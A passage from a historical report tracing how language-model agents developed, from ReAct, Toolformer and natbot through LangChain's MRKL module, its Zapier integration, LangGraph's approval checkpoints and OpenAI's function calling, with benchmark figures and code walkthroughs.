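Prompting outperformed training on the simulated tasks. On ALFWorld, BUTLER, which was trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, scored 37%, while the worst of the six ReAct prompts scored 48%. On WebShop, two trained systems scored about 29%, and human experts scored 59.6%.

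It is less certain that the thoughts were responsible. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of the method and attributed its success in ALFWorld mainly to examples that closely resembled the problem at hand, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, made it perform worse. That explanation is plausible because Yao and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each of the six types of ALFWorld task. Karpas and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in few-shot prompting when they reworded their arithmetic problems. But the criticism does not apply to the loop itself, since PaLM still played the game one action at a time from a written prompt.

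### Follow-up questions and programs

Ofir Press and colleagues published a simpler variant, self-ask, in the same month as ReAct. The examples in its prompt break a hard question into follow-up questions, each with an intermediate answer. The follow-up questions have their own label, so code can pick them out, send them to a search engine and insert the results as the intermediate answers. Search is the only tool, so the model chooses only what to ask and when to stop.

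In November 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues) dropped the loop. Its prompt shows word problems with solutions written as short Python programs, with variable names like `money_left`. The model writes a similar program for the new problem, and a Python interpreter runs it once at the end. On GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school word problems, this solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when the same model, OpenAI's Codex, reasoned in ordinary language. The gap widened to 61.2% against 23.1% when the researchers replaced a number in each problem with one of up to seven digits. So a prompt could get a large model to copy long numbers into a program fairly reliably, at least when the problem gave them as digits.

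### Driving a real browser

WebShop was a mock store, and Yao and colleagues pointed out that their models could not buy real products or edit Wikipedia. They warned that connecting a language model to an outside environment could be dangerous, and used only websites without private information.

By the end of September 2022, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, had already connected GPT-3 to a live browser with a script called *natbot*. Willison (2022) called it an "extremely devious hack" and explained that it opened a browser through the automation library Playwright and passed GPT-3 a text version of the page. The prompt gave the model an objective, the current address and a short list of commands for scrolling, clicking on a numbered element, typing text into a box and submitting a form. The first possible improvement on Friedman's list was "Better prompt". The whole repository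 is small, at 6.84 kilobytes according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, although that may be a compressed size.

In *ActGPT*, a hobby project built after ChatGPT came out, a GPT-3 model wrote browser-automation code to search Wikipedia, compose a post about ChatGPT and publish it on Twitter.

These scripts needed no training data and little code. Webb spent half a day looking through the source code of LangChain and ReAct to find what made them work. *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop* reports that the best he could find was a prompt of a few dozen lines. Simon Willison then wrote a minimal version in Python. *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* jokingly presents it as the popular nightmare in which an AI gets access to tools and breaks free.

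### TALM and Toolformer kept the training

Other researchers still trained models to call tools, but looked for ways to do it with less human work. In May 2022, three weeks after the MRKL paper, *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) fine-tuned Google's T5 models to write a tool's name and input followed by a marker. When the marker appeared, code called the tool and added the result to the text, and the model then wrote its answer.

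The training needed few demonstrations because the model produced most of its own. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 150 examples of tool use. The model then tried tool calls on a large set of questions with known answers, making up to 600 attempts per question. Attempts that led to the right answer joined the training set for the next round. After two rounds, a TALM model with 220 million parameters answered more accurately than a 3-billion-parameter model without tools. Each task took a single tool call. Parisi and colleagues wanted models that could call functions that "modify state" as well as look things up.

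Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, removed the need for questions with known answers. At Meta in February 2023, they gave GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of how to insert tool calls into text, and had it do the same to a large collection of web pages. Code then ran every call. A call stayed in the text only if its result helped the model to predict the words that followed:

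L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words given the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much a call must reduce the error to be kept. For example, a call that divides 400 by 1400 is useful just before "29%" and useless almost anywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text that passed this filter.

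The resulting model could use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search without any examples in its prompt. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4%, while the original GPT-3, which had about 25 times as many parameters but no tools, scored 14.0%. GPT-3 scored higher on trivia questions, with 65.9% against 48.8%.

Schick and colleagues blamed the second result partly on the model's inability to rephrase a search that had gone badly. They limited Toolformer to one call per input so that it wouldn't keep calling tools forever. It also could not feed one tool's output into another, because its training text contained no examples of that. For example, it could not get the date from the calendar and put it into a query to find out which team a footballer currently plays for. ReAct's prompt allowed both chained calls and new searches.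 The wrapper code also affected whether Toolformer called a tool at all. On one set of questions, Toolformer made a call only 8.5% of the time when the code always took the most likely next token. The researchers raised this to 100% by having the code start a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens.

### From choosing a module to choosing the next step

A router like MRKL's picks a module for each input, whereas the model in a ReAct loop uses the whole record so far to pick the next step, which can be to finish. The model chooses the tool, writes the arguments, reads the result, judges whether it is enough and writes the answer. AI21 had split some of these jobs between components, and Google had needed to train LaMDA to search repeatedly and decide when to reply. From September 2022, a person with an API key could get similar behaviour by describing it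 in a prompt.

Neither the programmer nor the user knows in advance how many steps a loop will take to answer a question. A router that makes a bad choice produces a bad answer, but a loop may recover on the next step or repeat the mistake indefinitely. Yao and colleagues' code limited ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, so the programmer still decided when the loop had to stop.

The programmer also fixes the list of callable tools, which determines whether the loop can change anything. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey, says that a language model performs an action when the tool it uses affects the external world. By that definition, most of what ReAct calls actions don't count, because reading Wikipedia doesn't change it. Submitting a form through natbot can be an action. Karayev's list had only one entry, a Python interpreter, but that let the system do anything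 Python could do on that machine.

Because the model's plan is ordinary text, a person can also edit it mid-run. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct was losing, Yao and colleagues deleted an invented claim from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. This only works if the wrapper pauses so that someone can read the thoughts.

### Why were prompts suddenly good enough?

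In May, Karpas and colleagues had found few-shot prompting too unreliable for their router. Their small test model explains part of the change, since ReAct also did badly with small models. With PaLM models of 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, prompting for ReAct gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four methods. With the 540-billion-parameter model, it did better than acting alone but worse than the two methods that didn't look anything up.

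Training still worked better than prompting. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, which in turn, once fine-tuned, beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. AI21 was right that training helps, and its advice still held for anyone with a small model and the means to train it. The hobbyists had neither, but they could rent a large model that someone else had trained.

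Instruction tuning, further training on examples of people's instructions and good responses, probably also helped. OpenAI released instruction-tuned models, called InstructGPT, in January 2022. With the ReAct prompt, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 78.4% on ALFWorld and PaLM scored 70.9%, though the original GPT-3 had only a third of PaLM's parameters. Yao and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 did better "possibly" because of the instruction tuning. Goodside's prompt had no examples to copy, so it presumably depended more on instruction tuning.

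The job was also easier. A search phrase can be slightly wrong and still work, unlike a calculator's input. If a search fails, ReAct's wrapper returns the names of five similar pages, and the model can try one of them. The model also had only three kinds of action to choose from on Wikipedia, compared with Jurassic-X's 55 modules. Yao and colleagues expected tasks with many possible actions to need more examples than a prompt could hold.

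People also accepted far less reliability than AI21 wanted. A method that gets 27.4% of HotpotQA questions right was good enough for a weekend project or a demonstration on Twitter, because the loop often worked.

We can only guess how much each of these factors contributed. Size is the only one that Yao and colleagues varied while keeping the model family and the prompt the same. PaLM and GPT-3 differ in training data as well as instruction tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Neither model was tested on the number words that AI21's prompt had failed on.

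## What did LangChain's first version do, and what became of MRKL in it?

By October 2022, a programmer who wanted a language model to search the web or do exact arithmetic could copy a prompt from a paper or a script from Twitter. Harrison Chase collected several of these methods into LangChain, a free Python library that installed with one command. Within a month it included an imitation of MRKL that had no trained router.

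### A side project of about 800 lines

LangChain began on Chase's personal GitHub account, with no company behind it. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, gives its original length as about 800 lines, but puts a question mark after the figure. He had met a few people at meetups who were building experimental things with language models, noticed common patterns in their projects, and put those patterns into code.

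LangChain's *Building applications with LLMs through composability*, the description that came with version 0.0.1, describes three things the first release could do. It could answer questions by self-ask with a search engine, such as one about the hometown of the reigning men's US Open champion. It could answer maths questions, such as how many of the integers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8. It could also insert a user's question into a prompt template, such as one that tells the model to think step by step. Much of this was an attempt to recreate projects that had appeared on Twitter. LangChain called a combination of pieces like a prompt, a model and a search engine a "chain".

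These chains looked up facts, calculated or wrote text. None was meant to change anything, so in Karnofsky's terms the first release was a kit for building tools.

According to LangChain's *Commit Graph*, the dated log of changes to the code, Chase made the first commit (a saved change) on 24 October 2022. Two days later he added a ReAct chain, in the same month that Yao and colleagues published the method. In a note on that change, Chase was unsure whether its interface for searching documents made sense. A chain for SQL databases followed on 27 October. Chase committed a first version of agents on 22 November, labelled "WIP" for work in progress, and on 28 November he added PAL, which Gao and colleagues had published that month.

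Outside contributors joined within weeks, and one of them connected AI21's Jurassic models to LangChain on 10 November. By 22 January 2023, LangChain's *Commit Graph* had 393 entries, a little over four per day since the project began.

### From reading a database to changing it

The database chain let a person ask a database questions in ordinary English. The model wrote a SQL command, code ran it, and the model turned the result into a sentence. One line of code both ran the command and fetched the rows it returned. This worked for questions, but commands that inserted or changed records caused an error because they returned no rows.

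On 29 November, Andrew Gleave's *Support SQL statements that return no results* fixed this. Gleave, an outside contributor, made the code check for rows before trying to collect them. In simplified form, the new version was:

```
cursor = connection.run(command)
if cursor.returns_rows:
    return str(cursor.fetchall())
return ""
```

Gleave also wrote a test that uses an OpenAI model and a temporary database recording that someone called Harrison works at a company called Foo. The test asks the chain to change Harrison's workplace to Bar and checks that the reply confirms the update. It then asks where Harrison works and expects the answer Bar.

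This has the same design as the second version of the shop program from earlier in the report, which runs the command before anyone has read it, but it was now in a library that anyone could install. Gleave accurately presented the patch as support for statements that return no rows. It has no approval step.

The patch did not remove a safeguard, because the old line also passed whatever the model wrote to the database and failed only afterwards, when it tried to collect the rows. Depending on how the database software saved changes, an update might have gone through before the error appeared. The chain had looked read-only because of the way it collected results, and the log contains no sign that anyone intended it to be.

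Programmers could tell the chain which tables to consider or ignore, using settings that another contributor had added on 16 November, according to LangChain's *Commit Graph*. However, the function that Gleave patched does not check which table a command names, or whether the command reads or writes, so a programmer who wanted a read-only chain still had to give it a read-only database account.

LangChain also expanded beyond databases. On 6 December a contributor added a component that runs commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer from the command line, and was already working on a version in which a language model would write the commands. In February 2023, Chase merged a change that can return a failed command's error message to the model so that it can correct the command, as LangChain's *Commit Graph* records. Later that month, LangChain added a database agent. *Commit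 Graph* lists its advantages over the original chain, which include double-checking queries and recovering from errors. Both changes made the systems more useful and more likely to finish a task without human help.

### A name, a function and a sentence

LangChain included an imitation of MRKL by 19 November 2022. Its 171 lines of code begin with the description "Attempt to implement MRKL systems". For each tool, the programmer supplies a name, a function to run and a short description. In the included example, the search function is described as "useful for searching" and the calculator as "useful for doing math".

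The code pastes the tools' names and descriptions into a prompt. LangChain's *ZeroShotAgent*, a reference page for a later version, shows the whole template. The short template opens with an instruction to answer "as best you can", then lists the tools, one per line. Its labels are the same as those in vgel's floor-area prompt, which LangChain also generated. It ends with the user's question and the word "Thought:", which the model continues.

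Unlike ReAct's prompts, this template has no worked examples, so it relies on the model to follow a written description of a format. LangChain's name for this type of agent is "zero-shot-react-description". "Zero-shot" is the usual term for a prompt without examples, and "description" refers to the sentences about the tools.

When the model stops writing, a short function drops blank lines from its reply and checks the last line. If that line begins with "Final Answer:", the rest of it goes to the user and the loop ends. Otherwise, the last line must begin with "Action Input:" and the one above it with "Action:". If either label is missing, the program halts with an error message that ends "something has gone terribly wrong".

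The November version of this code broke easily. The error would occur whenever the last line of the model's output had no label, as when a final answer ran over two lines or the model added a closing sentence after the action input. If the model named a tool that was not on the list, the lookup would fail and the program would crash. The loop also had no step limit, so a model that never wrote a final answer would keep calling tools, at the programmer's expense, until something else failed.

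Contributors fixed most of this in December. On the 6th, one changed the code to keep running after a request for a nonexistent tool, with the comment "Not yet tested, but very simple change". Chase improved the parsing on the 25th and added rules for stopping the loop on the 29th. A later version set a default limit of 15 steps. A reply that the code could not parse still halted the program by default, but the programmer could choose to send the error back to the model as an observation.

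### Everest in swimming pools

Suppose a programmer gives the November version a search function and a calculator, then asks how many 50-metre pools, laid end to end, would equal the height of Mount Everest. The question, the replies and the search result below are invented, but the code would assemble the text in this way. On the first call, the model receives:

```
(instructions, with Search and Calculator listed)
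Question: How many 50-metre pools would equal the height of Everest?
Thought:
```

The model writes a thought, an action and an action input, and the stop setting ends its reply there. The code finds the word "Search", runs the search function on the input, and adds the result. The second call sends:

```
(the same instructions)
Question: How many 50-metre pools would equal the height of Everest?
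Thought: I have to find out how high Everest is.
Action: Search
Action Input: height of Mount Everest in metres
Observation: 8,849 metres
Thought:
```

This time the model asks for the calculator. The code runs it in the same way, and the third call sends:

```
(the same instructions)
Question: How many 50-metre pools would equal the height of Everest?
Thought: I have to find out how high Everest is.
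Action: Search
Action Input: height of Mount Everest in metres
Observation: 8,849 metres
Thought: The height divided by 50 gives the number of pools.
Action: Calculator
Action Input: 8849 / 50
Observation: Answer: 176.98
Thought:
```

The model then writes a last thought and the line "Final Answer: About 177 pools". The parser removes the label, and the user sees "About 177 pools".

The code checks only the labels and the tool's name. If the search had returned 29,032 feet and the model had copied that number into the calculator, the loop would still have run and reported about 581 pools. AI21's question about share prices had the same weakness.

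### The router became a prompt

Early drafts of LangChain's module kept AI21's vocabulary. One has a class for a "router" and another that pairs it with "experts", the MRKL paper's word for modules. In another draft, the router class, MRKLRouterChain, fills in a prompt template and sends it to a language model, with no training involved. A later version replaced "router" and "expert" with "agent" and "tool".

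The more lasting names were ZeroShotAgent, which builds the prompt, and MRKLChain, which runs the loop. LangChain's source code describes ZeroShotAgent as the "Agent for the MRKL chain" and lists its type as zero-shot ReAct. MRKLChain is now just a convenience function that turns a list of names, functions and descriptions into one of these agents. So the part of LangChain named after AI21's MRKL paper uses ReAct, the method of Yao and colleagues, without the worked examples.

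LangChain's version keeps some of AI21's design. It still combines a language model with ordinary programs that have current or private information, records which program ran on what input, and combines several tools to answer one question. In LangChain, the model picks each step after seeing the last result, whereas the MRKL paper is less clear about what decides the order of the steps.

Adding a tool became much easier. AI21 had to retrain its router for each new module, while a LangChain user wrote one sentence describing the tool, without collecting data or needing access to the model's weights. The same code worked with any model that LangChain could call. After 10 November that included AI21's own models, so a user could have run an imitation of Jurassic-X on Jurassic-1 without the trained router that AI21 had considered essential.

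Every tool's description goes into every call, so each new tool lengthens the prompt and makes all questions slightly more expensive. A new tool can still draw questions away from the old ones, as a new module could in MRKL. A LangChain user can fix this by rewriting the description, but has to notice the problem first.

### Argument extraction moved inside the tools

Karpas and colleagues wanted developers to train and test argument extraction separately for each module. LangChain's MRKL code instead takes whatever follows "Action Input:", strips spaces and quotation marks from the ends, and passes the rest to the function.

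Many of the functions then used another prompt to do the extraction themselves. Pinecone's *Superpower LLMs with Conversational Agents*, a tutorial from a company that sells databases for AI applications, shows several runs of an agent. In one, the agent has LangChain's calculator and a small database of share prices for two invented companies, ABC and XYZ. Its task is to multiply the ratio of the two prices on 3 January by the same ratio on 4 January.

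The agent sends the database tool a phrase in English, and a second model call inside the tool turns it into SQL. The agent then sends the calculator "232.0/798.0 and 225.0/795.0". An ordinary calculator would reject this because it is two divisions joined by a word, but LangChain's calculator also contains a language model and returns both ratios. Multiplying the ratios gives the correct answer, 0.0823.

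With this arrangement, the agent does not have to write perfect SQL or even a valid sum. But a question now passes through two prompts before it reaches ordinary code, and the model can misread it at either step. LangChain users rented much larger models than the one that did badly with prompting in AI21's tests. Those models would probably have done better, but Pinecone's tutorial doesn't measure by how much.

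The user in that run apparently never got the answer, either. The programmer had limited the agent to three steps, and it used all three on the database and the two calculations. The printed run ends with an empty "Thought:" below the line containing 0.0823.

Pinecone also put almost the same question to another type of LangChain agent, designed for conversation. Its database tool returned both ratios correctly, but the agent then skipped the calculator and answered 0.4444, more than five times the correct value. Pinecone nevertheless wrote in its tutorial that the agent "still manages to solve the question". We can't tell from a single run how often this happened, but it shows how easily a wrong answer could pass when people judged an agent by reading its output. AI21's tests on generated problems would have marked it wrong.

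### What is the capital of Norway?

An MRKL system sends any input that doesn't suit another module to its general language model. LangChain's module has no such rule. Pinecone gave an agent only a calculator and asked it for the capital of Norway. The model first requested a tool called "Look up", which did not exist. When it was told to try another, it called the calculator with the input "N/A", which ended in an error.

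Pinecone fixed this by adding a plain language model as a second tool, described as being for general questions and logic. When asked again, the agent sent the question to this tool, which answered that the capital is Oslo. The new tool was the same OpenAI model that had just failed to answer. It could evidently have named the capital all along, but the prompt's list of tools and labels had led it to look for a tool to use.

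A LangChain user could restore AI21's fallback with a few lines of code, but in a weaker form. The fallback was part of MRKL's design, whereas in LangChain the programmer had to know it was needed and the model had to choose it from the list like any other tool.

LangChain users gave up the practice of training each connection on hundreds of examples and testing it on hundreds more before release. How much reliability they lost is unclear, because AI21 never published how often its router chose the right module. Gleave's test of the database update checks one sentence about one person. That is normal for ordinary software, where code that works once will usually work again, but it is much weaker evidence about a language model, which may respond differently when someone words the request another way.

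The code also has no field for recording what a tool can do to the outside world. It defines a search engine and a function that deletes customer records in the same way, with a name, a function and a one-sentence description. Chase added another setting to tools in January 2023, but it was for returning a tool's output directly to the user as the final answer. A programmer who wanted a person to approve deletions had to put that check inside the function.

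### Four lines of code and 20,000 actions

On 14 March 2023, this uniform treatment of tools allowed LangChain to add thousands of actions at once through Zapier, a service that connects web applications, for example by copying a form submission into a spreadsheet. Zapier's engineers wrote the code that let a LangChain agent use those connections. According to LangChain (2023), it covered more than 5,000 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and more than 20,000 actions. Setting up an agent took four lines of code, one of which turned every action the user had enabled into a callable tool with its name and description already written.

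The agent was the same zero-shot ReAct agent. In *Zapier Integration*, Knoop and Lewis include an example run with two actions, finding an email in Gmail and posting a message in Slack. The agent was asked to summarize the latest email about Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed a few days earlier, and to send the summary to a Slack channel. It searched the inbox of Ankush Gola, LangChain's other co-founder, found an email announcing the bank's new chief executive, and posted a two-sentence summary. The Slack message's record shows that it was sent about seven minutes before Gola committed the code.

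The agent's final answer reports that it has sent the summary. This was true, and the loop's record includes a link to the message.

Some of this toolkit's safeguards are written into prompts, which the model may or may not follow. The description of every Zapier action includes instructions not to invent parameters and, in capitals, to "STOP EXECUTION" if the model gets an empty response. A firmer safeguard is that the user has to log in to Zapier and enable each action before the agent can use it. Once the Slack action is enabled, however, the example agent posts its message without asking for approval.

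The description's length also limited how many of the 20,000 actions one agent could use. Its fixed part is more than 150 words long, and each enabled action gets its own copy. The GPT-3 models of the time accepted about 4,000 tokens, so fewer than twenty actions would have filled the prompt.

Knoop and Lewis include a second example for people who want "more explicit control". It is a workflow in which the programmer fixes the order of the steps: find the bank's email, have the model draft a reply, and send the draft to Gola in Slack. The model wrote a polite thank-you note that ended with the placeholder "[Your Name]". Because the draft went to Gola instead of the bank, a person could fix it or drop it first. Both examples use the same model and Zapier connection, and the second is closer to a tool AI only because of where the programmer sent the output.

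In both examples OpenAI provided the model, Zapier the actions and LangChain the code that connected them. The user who set up the agent chose which actions to enable, whereas AI21 had itself supplied the modules for Jurassic-X.

The Zapier connection did not last in this form. Zapier's *AI Actions* now directs developers to a newer service based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to callable tools. LangChain's JavaScript documentation page, *Agent with Zapier nla integration*, warns that the module no longer works with version 0.2.0 or later.

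### MRKL in langchain-classic

LangChain began retiring the MRKL module in version 0.1.0, when it also adopted stricter rules about version numbers, partly to have an official way of deleting old code. Its source code marks ZeroShotAgent and MRKLChain as deprecated, meaning they still work but new projects should avoid them. Their removal is set for version 1.0. In the deprecation notice, LangChain recommends LangGraph, a newer library by the same company, and lists support for tool calling, saved state and human-in-the-loop workflows among its advantages.

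Tool calling (or function calling) made most of the module's code unnecessary. A model that supports it returns a structured request that names a function and its inputs, so a wrapper no longer has to search the model's prose for a line that begins with "Action:". Human-in-the-loop support lets a program pause for a person to approve a step, which the 2022 module could not do by itself.

Version 1.0 came out on 20 October 2025, almost exactly three years after the first commit. Chase rebuilt the library around what the announcement calls the "core tool-calling loop", which he described as "now synonymous" with agents. The basic cycle was the same as in 2022. The old library moved to a separate package, langchain-classic, which the company has promised to support for an extended period.

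The MRKL module moved with it. The module's page in LangChain's current reference documentation, *mrkl*, still describes it as an attempt to implement the systems in AI21's paper.

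## Why did wrapper libraries spread, and did developers need them?

LangChain had far more users when it retired its MRKL code in October 2025 than when that code was new. Its GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that any GitHub user can add, rose from 5,000 in February 2023 to 18,000 by April 2023 and over 96,000 by December 2024, according to Contrary Research. Monthly downloads had reached 28 million by December 2024. In October 2025 Chase put them at 80 million for LangChain, and LangChain (2025) gave 90 million for LangChain and its sister library LangGraph together.

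Investors valued LangChain at $1.25 billion that month. On 13 November 2026 it announced that it had raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion. In the press release, LangChain (2026) reported that more than 7,000 organizations use LangSmith, its paid platform for monitoring, testing and running agents. The latest download figure is more than 350 million a month, according to nexi.fund's *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026).

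LangChain spread partly because of good timing. ChatGPT came out five weeks after Chase's first commit, and he credits it with changing everything for the project. OpenAI did not offer the ChatGPT model through its API until March 2023. In the meantime, many programmers who had seen what a chatbot could do wanted one that could answer questions about their own documents, and LangChain already had instructions for building one.

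### Eighty downloads per developer

Python's public package index counts a download whenever a machine fetches a file from it. The machine may belong to a programmer trying the library for the first time, but often it is a server that reinstalls every library to run a team's tests each time someone changes the code. In the same post, Chase mentions "over a million developers" and 80 million monthly downloads. If the million is about right, each developer accounts for 80 downloads a month, more than anyone would make by hand. A single team that makes 50 changes a day would produce about 1,000 a month.

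Download counts can also understate use, because a company that keeps its own copy of the package index can download the library once and serve it to all its staff.

Comparing the figures over time is even harder. According to nexi.fund, the 350 million includes Deep Agents, a newer LangChain library, and other projects that the 90 million left out. Since version 1.0, LangChain has also run on top of LangGraph, so installing LangChain downloads both and adds two to a combined count. Installing Deep Agents, which builds on both, adds three.

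The figure of 7,000 organizations doesn't measure how many use the wrapper, because LangSmith also works with agents written without any of LangChain's libraries. It doesn't show how many organizations pay, because LangSmith has a free tier. The company does not publish its revenue.

According to the press release, Clay, a company that makes sales software, monitors hundreds of millions of agent runs a month with LangSmith. This figure comes closer to measuring use than the others in the release, so people do run these systems at scale. But none of the published figures separates runs that looked something up from runs that changed something, a breakdown that would help answer the question of tools and agents.

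### GPT Index and a hundred others

Jerry Liu, who had worked at the same startup as Chase, released a library called GPT Index in November 2022. It addressed a narrower problem than LangChain did, which was that long documents didn't fit in a GPT-3 prompt.

GPT Index cut the document into chunks and had the model summarize them in groups, then summarize groups of summaries, until one layer was short enough to fit in a prompt. To answer a question, the model read the top layer, chose the most promising summary and moved down to the chunks or summaries beneath it. With ten items in each group, three choices are enough to find one chunk among a thousand. Each choice is a routing step that uses a written prompt, as in LangChain's version of MRKL. After a wrong choice near the top, the model won't find the answer unless the code tries another branch.

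Liu renamed the library LlamaIndex in early 2023, and it grew into a general kit for connecting models to documents. It later gained agents, but its main purpose was still to look things up for a person, which makes a typical LlamaIndex program a tool AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Many more libraries followed, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, a paper from December 2025, reports more than 100 open-source agent frameworks on GitHub. It is unlikely that so many teams would have written and given away their own versions if the central part were difficult to write. Developers who disliked LangChain also had plenty of other free code to choose from, so no library's owners could have held back the spread of agents by withdrawing theirs.

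### Connectors, models and templates

The agent loop was a small part of what LangChain offered. Chase says the main additions after the launch were more integrations and a set of templates that let a developer start on a common task in about five lines of code.

An integration, or connector, is code that links the library to one outside product, such as a particular database, search engine or file format. Each product has its own login method, limits and error messages. Writing one connector takes perhaps an afternoon, but writing twenty takes a tedious month, and each one breaks whenever the company behind the product changes something. LangChain got volunteers to share that work. VentureBeat's *Reduce model integration costs while scaling AI* quotes Chase as putting the number of contributors at 4,500, and LangChain advertises more than 1,000 integrations.

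The most popular template was probably the one for answering questions about a collection of documents, which used a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The code splits the documents into passages and turns each into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also turns the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the nearest vectors and pastes them into the prompt. None of this is hard to program, but somebody new to it in early 2023 would have had to find out what the steps were.

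LangChain also let developers change models without rewriting the rest of the program, which is very useful when a better or cheaper model comes out every few months. Chase still lists this neutrality among the main benefits of the company's products. But Move the Needle's *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* notes that developers still have to test how each model behaves. A prompt that works with one model may fail with another, even if the library gives both the same interface. Many companies that serve models have also copied OpenAI's API format, so switching among those often means changing little more than an address and a model name.

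The library also included prompts, such as the few dozen lines of English that Matt Webb had found in its source code. For a beginner, these may have been the most valuable part of the library, but they were also the easiest to copy.

### The loop in a hundred lines

Simon Willison's ReAct script of March 2023 gives ChatGPT three tools: a Wikipedia search, a search of Willison's blog and a calculator. The prompt describes the tools and shows one sample session. The code looks for a line that starts with "Action:", runs the function named there and sends back the result as an observation. By default, it stops after at most five turns.

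The script leaves out most of what makes software dependable. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the program crashes. If it writes an action in slightly the wrong format, the loop ends as though the model had finished. A Wikipedia search with no results also causes a crash, because the code always takes the first result. The calculator passes the model's text to Python's `eval`, which will evaluate 4 * 7 but will also run an expression that deletes files, so a script meant only to look things up and calculate could also take actions its developer never intended.

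Colin Eberhardt's *Re-implementing LangChain in 100 lines of code* followed in May 2023. Eberhardt, a software engineer at the British consultancy Scott Logic, rebuilt LangChain's agent in JavaScript, with a search engine and a calculator, to understand what the library did beneath its layers of code. He kept LangChain's prompt almost unchanged. For follow-up questions he added a second prompt, also modelled on LangChain's, which has the model use the conversation so far to rewrite the new question so that it makes sense alone. For example, "And how tall is it in feet?" becomes "How tall is Mount Everest in feet?", and the agent loop runs on the rewritten question.

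His version doesn't limit the number of steps or handle a tool name that isn't on the list. It works with only one company's models, and anyone who wants a third tool has to write it.

Both scripts reproduce the agent but leave out the connectors, which is a limited loss because most programs need only a few. A company that only needs its model to read one database has no use for the other 999 integrations. The agent itself had never been large. The first version of LangChain's MRKL module wasn't much longer than these scripts, and its parser failed about as easily as Willison's.

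We can't tell from these scripts whether their developers would have written them without LangChain. Eberhardt was copying it. Willison started from the ReAct paper and a post by Webb, who had been reading LangChain's source. A hundred-line script is easy to write for someone who has already seen what it needs to contain.

### A month on a recipe bot

Developers who tried to build products with LangChain had a different complaint. In July 2023 Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, published *The Problem With LangChain*. He had been building a chatbot to recommend recipes from Tasty, BuzzFeed's food brand. LangChain's demos worked, but things broke when he tried to change how the agent behaved, and the documentation didn't help. After what he considered a wasted month, he wrote a simpler ReAct loop himself, and he reports that its conversations were immediately better and more accurate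 than the LangChain version's.

Woolf also compared short programs for translating a sentence into French. The LangChain version took about as much code as the one using OpenAI's own library, but the programmer had to learn several extra concepts to use LangChain. Woolf was not a neutral judge, since he had by then released a small rival library, simpleaichat, but his comparison is easy to check.

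Octomind, a startup whose agents write and repair automated tests for websites, used LangChain in its product for about a year and explained in June 2024 why it had removed the library. The company wanted one agent to start others, and it wanted to change which tools an agent could call depending on what had happened so far. LangChain provided no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so the company had scaled back its plans to fit the library. Its engineers were spending as much time understanding and debugging LangChain as building features.

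That second wish is relevant to the choice between tool and agent. A developer might want an agent to have only read access until a person has approved its plan, and only then give it the function that changes records. This takes an `if` statement in a hand-written loop, but in a library that hides the loop, the developer first has to find out where to put it.

Chase accepts much of the criticism. He lists faults that the company could fix, including updates that broke users' programs, outdated documentation and hidden prompts, which the library sends to the model without showing the developer. The demand for more control was harder to meet because the original library hid details to make it easier to use, a choice Chase describes as having "traded power for ease of use."

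### LangGraph and the slow approval

The company responded with LangGraph, which it began in the summer of 2023 and released in January 2024. Octomind's post came out after that release but described the older library.

In LangGraph, the developer writes each step as a function and specifies which steps can follow which. The result can be a workflow or an agent loop, depending on whether the code or the model's reply determines the next step. The library adds no prompts and saves the state throughout the run.

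The saved state lets an agent wait for approval even if the server restarts, which short scripts don't handle. Adding an approval step to Willison's script would be trivial if the approver were sitting at the keyboard, because the program could simply ask and wait. Move the Needle gives the example of a retailer whose agent proposes a refund that a staff member has to clear. The staff member may be off until Monday. If the server restarts before then, a plain loop loses everything, because it keeps its text in memory. LangGraph stores a checkpoint and resumes the run from there once somebody approves.

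A competent programmer could build this with a database table, but it takes considerably longer than the loop did and has to handle cases such as a crash after the refund went out but before the program recorded it. The case for a library is therefore stronger here than for the original agent. After making it easy to let a model act, LangChain added code that made it easier to have a person approve the action first. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) lists human approval of sensitive actions among the features LangGraph can add to a workflow, but the developer still has to switch it on.

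### Model providers take over the format

While developers argued about LangChain, model providers were taking over its job. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after LangChain connected its agents to Zapier, and Zapier was one of the first plugins. To offer a plugin, a company put a file on its website describing, partly in plain English, the requests its service accepted. ChatGPT received the description, decided when to use the service and wrote the request. The model provider supplied the wrapper, and the user needed no code. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024 in favour of custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services in much the same way.

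Function calling, which OpenAI released on 13 June 2023, gave the same ability to programmers. The developer sends a description of each function along with the user's message, in a fixed format:

```
{"name": "get_share_price",
 "description": "Closing price of a share on a given day",
 "parameters": {"company": "string", "date": "string"}}
```

(The real format is slightly longer.) If the model needs the function, it returns a structured request instead of prose:

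```
{"name": "get_share_price",
 "arguments": {"company": "ABC", "date": "2023-01-03"}}
```

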